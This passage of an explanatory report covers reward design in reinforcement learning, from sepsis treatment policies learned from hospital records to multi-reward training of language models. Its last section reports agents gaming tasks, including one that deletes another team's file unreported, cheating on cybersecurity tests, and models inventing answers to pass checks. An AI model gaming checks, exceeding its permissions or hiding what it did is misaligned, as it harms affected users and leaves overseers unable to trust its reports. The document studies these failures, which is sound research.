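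This check is useful and puts no hardware at risk from an untested policy, but it covers only behaviour that the human operators produced. An operator who fails to open the scissors has no reason to hold them slightly open for as long as possible, whereas a trained agent might discover that doing so increases its reward.

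## Healthcare: learning treatment from records

No hospital would let an untrained program try out drug doses on patients, so researchers usually use offline reinforcement learning, which learns treatment policies from records of what doctors did and what happened next. As Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Prediction*, this avoids the ethical and practical problems of experimenting in real time.

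Learning from records also makes a wrong reward hard to notice. When the agents in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation blocked a slip road, anyone watching could see the stationary cars. A policy learned from records has never been used to treat anyone, so its designers have only a list of recommended doses. They have to estimate how patients would have fared on those doses, and they often judge the result by the same reward they used in training.

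Most of this research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but nobody knows the best balance of the two for each patient. Fluids raise blood pressure but can overload the lungs and kidneys, while vasopressors raise it by narrowing the blood vessels.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), learned from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US hospital. The researchers described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and grouped similar measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days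 and −100 if not, with no rewards during treatment.

The researchers built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose policy had the best lower confidence limit. Picking the best of 500 tends to favour a lucky estimate, so they tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. These records did not include 90-day survival, so they used deaths in hospital instead.

The policy's median estimated return was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In the test records, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

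### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from records produced by another. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, which relies most on patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

A patient's weight is the product of the ratios for each recorded dose, where each ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose that dose divided by the probability that doctors would. For example, doctors might give a high dose to one in ten patients in a certain condition, while the new policy always gives it. If there is only one decision, patients who received the high dose have a weight of 10 and everyone else has a weight of 0, so only 100 of 1,000 records contribute to the estimate.

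Far fewer records count towards the estimate when treatment involves more decisions. The stays used to build the AI Clinician averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of choosing the recommended dose at each step, about one stay in 16,000 would match the recommendations throughout (2¹⁴ = 16,384), so 17,083 admissions would contain about one match. Real matches are not independent, and evaluators can let the new policy choose other doses occasionally, which brings more records into the estimate. The result can still depend heavily on a few patients.

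Confounding arises when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome, and a larger database would not solve it. Suppose 100 frail and 100 robust patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see who is frail. They give a drug to 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the robust ones. The drug has no effect, and 50% of frail patients and 90% of robust patients survive with or without it. The records would then show that 58% of treated patients and 82% of untreated patients survived, which would make the drug appear harmful.

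- Treated patients: (0.5 × 80 + 0.9 × 20) / 100 = 58% survive.
- Untreated patients: (0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 80) / 100 = 82% survive.

A policy learned from these records would withhold the drug even if it raised everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, since only 68% of treated patients would then survive. Confounding could also explain part of the AI Clinician's result on matching doses, if doctors depart furthest from usual doses when a patient is doing badly.

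Off-policy evaluation can favour a policy that never treats critically ill patients. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that doctors almost always treat these patients, so their records get weights near zero. Most of the deaths then drop out of the estimate.

Different estimators can also disagree. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used three estimators to compare several policies with doctors' treatment on 725 stays.

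| Estimator | Doctors | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust (adds a model of expected returns) | 5.06 | 5.98 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 5.27 | 9.94 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 10.82 | 9.88 |

The AI Clinician scores higher than the doctors on two estimators and lower on the third. The third also gives the doctors about twice the value that the other two do, perhaps because of how its formula handles stays of different lengths. The formula averages the rewards at each step over the patients still in treatment. If every patient survives and earns 15, half of them after one step and half after two, the average is 7.5 for the first step and 15 for the second. These add up to 22.5, although no patient earned more than 15.

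### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method excludes every patient who received a drug when it evaluates this policy, leaving only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-drug policy. But they also concede that a policy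 can score well because of which patients' treatment happens to match it, and a policy that does give drugs could benefit from this in less obvious ways.

The developers also argued that the system was cautious, because they had allowed it to recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third of the total.

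Simulated patients treated by the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatment, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

Jeter and colleagues had also shown one patient for whom the recommended doses looked wrong. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single case proves little and that this one came from a different model, which Jeter's team had trained on 5,366 patients. All of these patients had received both fluids and vasopressors, so the model could not learn when to start either treatment. Komorowski's team accepted that the four-hour steps in their own system were coarse. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed testing on new patients.

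Three of the developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had already co-written a paper on the evaluation problem, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). Both sides therefore knew the scores were uncertain and disagreed mainly about how much to conclude from them.

### Survival, organ failure or both

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted more attention to low blood pressure, which doctors try to correct within hours. The developers preferred to reward survival because it is what matters to patients, and because treatment aimed at improving short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.

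Survival, however, is a poor signal to learn from. It is observed only once, after many decisions, and it depends on the patient's condition as well as the treatment. Many researchers therefore use the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), for a total of up to 24.

| Reward | Typical form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 100 for survival, −100 for death | Does not show which decisions mattered |
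| Organ failure | Reward for each fall in SOFA | Can improve without better survival |
| Mixture | Both, often with other measurements | Someone has to set the weights |

Even a reward based on survival must specify which deaths count. The AI Clinician counted deaths within 90 days. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, count only deaths before the patient leaves intensive care, because they think an agent should be penalised only for outcomes it can control. They worry that penalising a death 60 days after discharge would teach the agent that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

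The choice of which deaths to count matters most when a reward also favours short stays. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) warns that such a reward can encourage premature discharge. Suppose the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, minus 1 for each day in hospital. Sending a patient home three days early adds 3. If it also raises the risk of dying at home by 2 percentage points, a reward that counts only deaths in hospital leaves out that harm. Counting deaths within 90 days would subtract 0.02 × 200 = 4 from the expected reward, so early discharge would lower it by 1 overall.

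*TECM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied doses of the blood thinner heparin, points out that platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 on SOFA, while 99 scores 2. It smooths the score so that small changes in the patient produce small changes in the reward. SOFA also counts some treatments, and smoothing does not correct for this. Starting the vasopressor noradrenaline can raise the circulation score from 1 to 3 even when the drug is helping, so a reward based on SOFA partly penalises the treatment itself.

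### What one mixed reward implies

Wu and colleagues use a mixture to train SepsisAgent, a language model that tries out doses on a simulator learned from records before recommending one. One ingredient is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. For each four-hour step, the main part of the reward is:

−0.125 × rise in SOFA − 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

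The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the lactate term stays between −2 and 2. Wu and colleagues also subtract 0.025 when the SOFA score is above zero and unchanged, and at the end they add 15 if the patient survives or subtract 15 if the patient dies.

A two-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.25. A one-unit rise in lactate lowers it by 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. On these two terms alone, a one-unit fall in lactate would offset three organ systems going from normal to the worst possible score. The final reward should usually prevent such a choice, because a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death also lowers the expected reward by 1.5 (0.05 × 30). But this depends on the simulator predicting deaths correctly. Weighting lactate this heavily relative to SOFA needs a clinical justification, which designers could seek by asking doctors to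 rank pairs of patients.

The tanh function also treats gradual and sudden changes differently. Three one-unit falls in lactate, one per step, give a total reward of 4.57, while a single three-unit rise gives a penalty of only 1.99. If a patient's lactate falls from 4 to 1 over 12 hours and then jumps back to 4, the patient is no better off, but the agent has gained 2.58. The same kind of fault made the bicycle go round in circles. Applying tanh to the lactate level and rewarding the change in the result would remove the fault, because the gains and losses would cancel. An agent training in an imperfect simulator might produce this pattern, though a doctor could hardly do so on purpose.

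### Penalties and exclusions

Wu and colleagues also subtract 10 when treatment breaks sepsis guidelines. Zhao argues that designers should not rely on large penalties to express absolute clinical prohibitions, because optimisation can trade them away. In this reward, survival is worth 30 more than death, so breaking a guideline increases the expected reward if it seems to raise the chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. A simulator could easily overestimate the benefit of a treatment that doctors rarely gave.

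A later step weakens the penalty further. To keep training stable, Wu and colleagues multiply the total reward by 0.1 and set a minimum of −2. Ignoring the smaller terms, a death scores −1.5 without a violation and −2 with one, instead of −2.5, so half of the penalty is lost when a patient dies. After training, SepsisAgent followed the guidelines in 97.95% of its decisions, so the penalty reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

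The alternative is to remove forbidden treatments from the available actions, as the fusion researchers did with the coils. This suits rules without exceptions, but the guidelines may have some. The doctors in the test records followed them in 94.76% of decisions, and some of their departures may have been right for the patient.

Designers can also limit the risk to each patient. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) require a high probability that a patient stays within safe limits throughout treatment, including between check-ups. Like ESR, this requirement concerns individual runs rather than average harm. In their experiments, letting the policy choose when to reassess patients made treatment safer and more effective than equally spaced check-ups.

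The same group's benchmark, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), bases its reward on SOFA, with a penalty for using vasopressors, and reports lactate separately as a measure of safety. Nobody has to decide how to weight lactate against SOFA, and a tester can see when a policy improves one but worsens the other.

### Changing only the reward

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies with the same algorithm and settings on four different rewards. One used survival alone, one combined it with SOFA and lactate, and one combined it with a score based on vital signs. They learned the fourth from discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital:

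1. A language model reads each summary and rates the course of the illness from 1 to 5. It also rates how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment.
2. An algorithm pairs patients who have different ratings.
3. A neural network learns a reward for each step, so that the better-rated patient in each pair has the higher total. Pairs count for more when the ratings are further apart and the summaries are more relevant.

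Three clinicians also rated 150 of the summaries. The language model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as the clinicians' ratings matched each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The scale still contains value judgements. A rating of 1 means death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline, 2 means death after a long and largely irreversible illness, and 3 means survival with severe complications. The scale therefore ranks every survival above every death and a drawn-out death above a quick one, and some patients would disagree with both rankings.

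The policy trained on the summaries favoured minimal treatment for less ill patients and moderate fluids for sicker ones, while those trained on outcome-based rewards favoured more aggressive treatment. To compare the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' actual doses were from each policy's recommendations. For the summary-based policy, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the strongest link of any policy. The same increase was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, much the same as for the survival-only policy.

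Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations. A policy that recommends little treatment will differ most from the decisions of doctors who gave a lot, and those doctors were often treating the sickest patients. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how they deteriorated later. Doctors in the study who departed from the summary-based policy also gave higher doses, but this is almost true by definition because that policy recommends low ones.

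The results followed the same pattern among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but the associations were weaker. Tan and colleagues trained new policies on the Amsterdam data, so these results support the method more than they support any particular policy.

### Automating clinical reward design

Xu and colleagues built medR, a system that automates more of the process. A language model selects the measurements that matter for a disease, clinicians check the selection, and the model writes several candidate rewards. Each candidate computes a health score for the patient, with less weight on older measurements. It rewards increases in that score and subtracts a penalty for treatment. The system compares the candidates on three objectives: agreement with patients' outcomes, caution about old data, and efficient use of treatment. It finds the Pareto front and picks the candidate closest to the ideal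 point.

Xu and colleagues trained policies on different rewards for three treatments and estimated their value by weighted importance sampling.

| Reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate measures only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Mixture | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

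The reward based on survival alone did worst for sepsis and ventilation. For dialysis, the estimates are too uncertain to tell the rewards apart, since medR's confidence interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5. Another language model wrote the reward used for scoring, so the scores may favour policies trained on similar rewards.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mixtures do badly because an agent can collect stability bonuses by keeping a patient stable without making them better. medR avoids this by using the form of potential-based shaping, but it has no separate survival reward whose goal the shaping could preserve. After the intermediate rewards cancel, the total is the final health score minus the starting score and the penalty for treatment. If the designers set the final score to zero, as the shaping theorem requires, the best policy would be to treat nobody. The final score therefore has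 to stay in the reward, and the quality of the learned policy depends on how well that score measures health.

Xu and colleagues say that slight changes in a reward's weights can change a policy profoundly, and cite work on ventilation by Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, as evidence. Zhao therefore recommends making sensitivity to the reward a main part of any study. If small changes produce very different treatments, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and should not pick a version just because it scores best.

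### From records to patients

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a ladder with six rungs:

1. **Formulation:** clinicians and others affected agree that the states, actions and reward make sense.
2. **Identification:** the records contain enough relevant cases and information to compare treatments.
3. **Estimation:** several off-policy estimators, with their uncertainty, favour the policy.
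4. **Stress testing:** the result survives changes in the reward, the patients and the assumptions about missing information.
5. **Prospective study:** the policy helps when clinicians use it with new patients.
6. **Monitoring:** it continues to help as patients and practice change.

Most published work stops at the third or fourth rung. Testing a policy at many hospitals does not by itself move it higher, since the AI Clinician's test at 128 hospitals still used old records. OVISS, a study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, also learned from past records. The Bottom Line's appraisal, *OVISS*, suggests that reinforcement learning can avoid confounding better than an ordinary observational study because it combines many measurements that change over time. This may help with recorded differences between patients, but it cannot correct for what doctors saw but nobody recorded.

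*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* considers kidney injury after surgery as well as blood pressure during it. The researchers had no simulator, so they judged their policy by its agreement with physicians and by a modified importance sampling method that compresses extreme weights. Compressing the weights makes the estimate steadier but also changes how much each patient's outcome counts.

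Claims about benefit and harm in this field therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mortality was lowest when doses matched the AI Clinician's | Past records |
| A heparin policy would cut mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% (Liu and colleagues) | Inferred from past records |
| General-purpose language models with a patient simulator overdosed in 7% to 10% of stays, against 0.8% for SepsisAgent (Wu and colleagues) | Simulated treatment, with failures checked by four experts |
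| Pursuing short-term targets can worsen long-term survival (Komorowski and colleagues) | Earlier clinical research, with people choosing the treatment |

Only the last row concerns harm from treatment that real patients received, and no learned policy chose that treatment. Pan and colleagues' findings on insulin also come from a simulator. According to its abstract, the heparin study's policies "reduce mortality", but no patient received treatment based on them.

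Prospective experiments are more common in mobile health, where a poor decision usually means an unhelpful message. Zhao describes trials that repeatedly randomise whether a phone sends someone a prompt, for example to be more active. These trials can show that a prompt changes what people do next, but they often do not measure whether it improves their long-term health.

In intensive care, a hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which staff do not see the system's recommendations for current patients. This shows whether the system works with live data and how often it disagrees with doctors, at no risk to patients. It cannot show what happens when doctors see the advice and follow, change or ignore it, so a later trial has to test the doctors and the system together.

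## Language models trained on several rewards

Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, so language models can learn from huge numbers of their own attempts. Developers also add rewards for length, format or style, because a correct answer may still be far too long or badly formatted. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that the usual method is to add the rewards together and train on the total.

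### From a group of answers to an update

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Software scores each answer on every reward and adds up the scores.
3. The algorithm compares each total, r, with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage.
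4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is:

advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an answer earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being short, and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 1.41 |
| Right and long | 1 | 0 |
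| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 |

The right but long answer and the wrong but short one get the same advantage, because the algorithm sees only the total.

### When the most variable reward dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the rewards that vary most have the most influence on the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

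They saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. For one passage it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.57 for accuracy and 0.99 for readability, a total of 1.56. A genuine Japanese translation scored 0.69 and 0.40, a total of 1.09. The English sentence had the higher total because it scored 0.59 more for readability and only 0.12 less for accuracy.

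MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward, dividing by that reward's standard deviation, and then adds the advantages. In a group containing only these two outputs, each would get an advantage of 1 for one reward and −1 for the other, so they would tie. With two uncorrelated rewards and a large group, each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the combined advantage, whatever the rewards' units.

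A language model judge preferred the GRPO-trained Llama model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the MO-GRPO-trained model's. MO-GRPO also had the highest score in the other four combinations of model and language. But a developer who cares more about accuracy than readability still has to set weights.

GDPO also normalises each reward separately. It then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch of questions, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed. Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned that GRPO loses information. If a question has two answers and one earns nothing, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other answer earns one reward or both. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when that answer earns both.

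Liu and colleagues compared the methods on AIME, a mathematics competition, with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Their smallest model originally got 29.8% of answers right but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

Separate normalisation may not suit every task. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested four versions of a similar method on an agent that searches for information, and none beat a single combined reward. Verma attributes this to correlations between the rewards, but one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the evidence is limited. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO itself for a search agent.

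Separate normalisation does not always recover the lost information either. Li and colleagues prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that the two sets of advantages cancel exactly when three answers all total 1, two by earning the first reward and one by earning the second. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who say that separate normalisation helps in this case. If every answer in a group is either right but long or wrong but short, the model therefore learns nothing from that group about which kind is better.

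### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Liu and colleagues' smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. When they reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for a larger model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Li and colleagues explain this with a model of a single question. The language model can guess, work the problem out, or do something that earns nothing. Correctness and brevity each earn 0 or 1:

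- A guess is always short, and is right with probability η.
- Working it out gives an answer that is both right and short with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and is right with probability ρ.

Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. Working out the answer gives a correct one 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, for an average total reward of 1.01. Guessing gives a correct answer only 10% of the time but always a short one, so its average total is higher, at 1.10.

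Their theorem says that the probability of guessing approaches 1, even if the model starts out mostly working problems out. It assumes that:

- the rule for combining rewards treats them interchangeably, never gives less for earning more of them, and gives more for one than for none;
- η and ρ are both below 1;
- each update equals its average over all the groups the model might sample, so chance plays no part.

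The proof starts from the difference in average reward between guessing and working it out:

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. A higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage, so guessing also has the higher average advantage throughout training. As the model samples more guesses, training reinforces guessing more often.

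The decline may take a long time to appear. In one calculation, the model initially worked problems out 45% of the time and guessed 5% of the time. Working problems out became more common at first, but after about 10,000 updates the model guessed 99% of the time.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what people want. If they value correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, the switch to guessing does harm only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. Someone who values the two equally should accept the guesses. For everyone else, the sum gives the wrong trade-off between correctness and brevity.

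### Why a smaller weight may not help

Giving brevity a smaller weight may not fix the problem under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight. With an ordinary policy-gradient method, which does not divide by the standard deviation, any brevity weight below ρ times the correctness weight would work in this model.

Suppose brevity is worth 0.1, and the model writes four wrong answers to a hard question, only one of them short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043. The short answer's advantage is 0.075 / 0.043 = 1.73. It would also be 1.73 if brevity were worth 1 or 0.001. Reducing the weight on brevity therefore doesn't reduce its influence on questions the model usually gets wrong.

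The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, whose advantage depends on more than the total reward. In Li and colleagues' calculations with ρ at 0.9, a model trained with MO-GRPO ended up guessing when η was 0.1, but from the same starting point it kept working problems out when η was 0.2.

### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

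| Training reward | pass@4 | Average tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Only if right and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The model trained on the summed reward stopped working problems out and wrote nine-token guesses. Training also settled on guessing when the reward required answers to be both right and short, even though wrong guesses earned nothing. Guesses earned this reward 20.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the model trained on correctness alone. A better policy existed, since the gated model reached 33.2%.

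In another test, the second reward was given for negative answers, to imitate a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. A weight of 0.1 on this reward did little harm to Qwen3-4B, which kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040 and gave almost only negative answers. A developer who tested the weight only on the larger model could easily have assumed it was safe for the smaller one.

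The same problem appeared in programming, where the second reward was for speed. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, Qwen3-4B wrote fast programs that were often wrong, and its pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone. The gate kept pass@4 at 0.595 and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The gate gives the secondary reward only when the answer has earned the primary one. With a primary reward P, a secondary reward A and a constant λ, the formula is:

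reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

Li and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives these rewards:

| Answer | Half the sum | Only if right and short | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short, and a long correct answer still gets some reward. Li and colleagues prove that in their one-question model, training with the gate always ends with the language model working the problem out, for any positive λ, provided η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

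Like other single rewards, the gate can trade correctness for brevity on average, even though it looks like strict priority for correctness. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and never short, and another is right 50% of the time and always short. At λ = 1, their average rewards are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second model scores higher, whereas strict priority would rank the first higher. At λ = 0.1, the averages are about 0.55 and 0.5, so the first model scores higher, as it would under strict priority. The theorem does not cover this kind of trade, because guessing and working out the answer have the same chance of being both right and short. In the experiment, the gated model's answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower.

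Liu and colleagues had tested a similar condition earlier in 2026, giving the length reward only to correct answers. In a larger model trained with GDPO, the condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable.

### Deciding which reward to trust

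A gate needs a primary reward, which Li and colleagues choose automatically. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how much more probable each copy's answers have become, per token, than they were under the original model. They choose the reward that caused the smallest change, because they expect an easily exploited reward to push a model towards behaviour it would rarely have shown before.

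This selected the correctness reward in every test on the two Qwen models. The other rewards changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as the correctness reward did. However, Li and colleagues had invented these other rewards and deliberately made several of them easy to exploit.

The method can also favour the wrong reward. In the one-question model, the change equals the negative natural logarithm of how often the original model showed the rewarded behaviour. If the original model guessed 20% of the time and worked problems out 5% of the time, the changes would be 1.6 for brevity and 3.0 for correctness, and the method would favour brevity because its change is smaller. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. Most developers already know that correctness matters more than length and can skip this step.

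A gate also does not help when the primary reward has a loophole. A program that passes the tests by tampering with them earns the correctness reward and may also earn the speed reward. Developers then need a better test or a method such as gradient routing.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's search agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by looking up passages. Its first reward with several parts was a weighted sum of:

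- F1, which measures how closely the answer's words match the reference answer, from 0 to 1;
- a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages;
- a penalty for each search;
- a penalty for repeating similar searches;
- a penalty for badly formed search commands.

By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question and scoring well for using the passages. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was too low and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

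Verma then made the other four parts depend on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

The sigmoid function makes the multiplier on the bonus and penalties rise smoothly, from 0 when F1 is 0 to 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a partly right answer can earn part of the bonus. A run without this multiplier did worse, and a run trained on F1 alone collapsed after the agent began making needless searches. The evidence comes from one project, and its test results varied. Two tests of the same later version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%.

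Gating penalties, unlike gating bonuses, can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. An agent that makes 20 pointless searches and answers wrongly receives no penalty, so its reward is 0. If the penalties for a correct answer exceeded its bonus by 2, its reward would be 1 − 0.73 × 2 = −0.46. A designer who uses this formula should keep the penalties small or apply them to every answer. Verma also warns that a gate cannot help when nearly every answer is wrong, because the agent then receives almost no reward to learn from.

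### How often current agents game their tasks

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their full training rewards, so outsiders test the finished agents instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports how often each cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

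The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. It counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on the model's ability.

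*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. In each of its eight tests, a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the file describing a task was empty, and the model could pass a loose automatic check by inventing an answer. In another, a customer-service agent could send its rating link to friendly customers and leave it out for angry ones.

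Gaming rose in all four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier rate. In one pair, the later training also included another method. The average increase was much larger on coding tests (301%) than on the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training involved code. Some of the rise reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

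Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told models not to use the exploit that each test measured. This reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, and one model that already had a low rate did not improve. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales test, where agents could record invalid sales to reach a quota, but fell much less in the coding tests. Developers could expect a smaller benefit in practice, because they can forbid only the exploits they know about.
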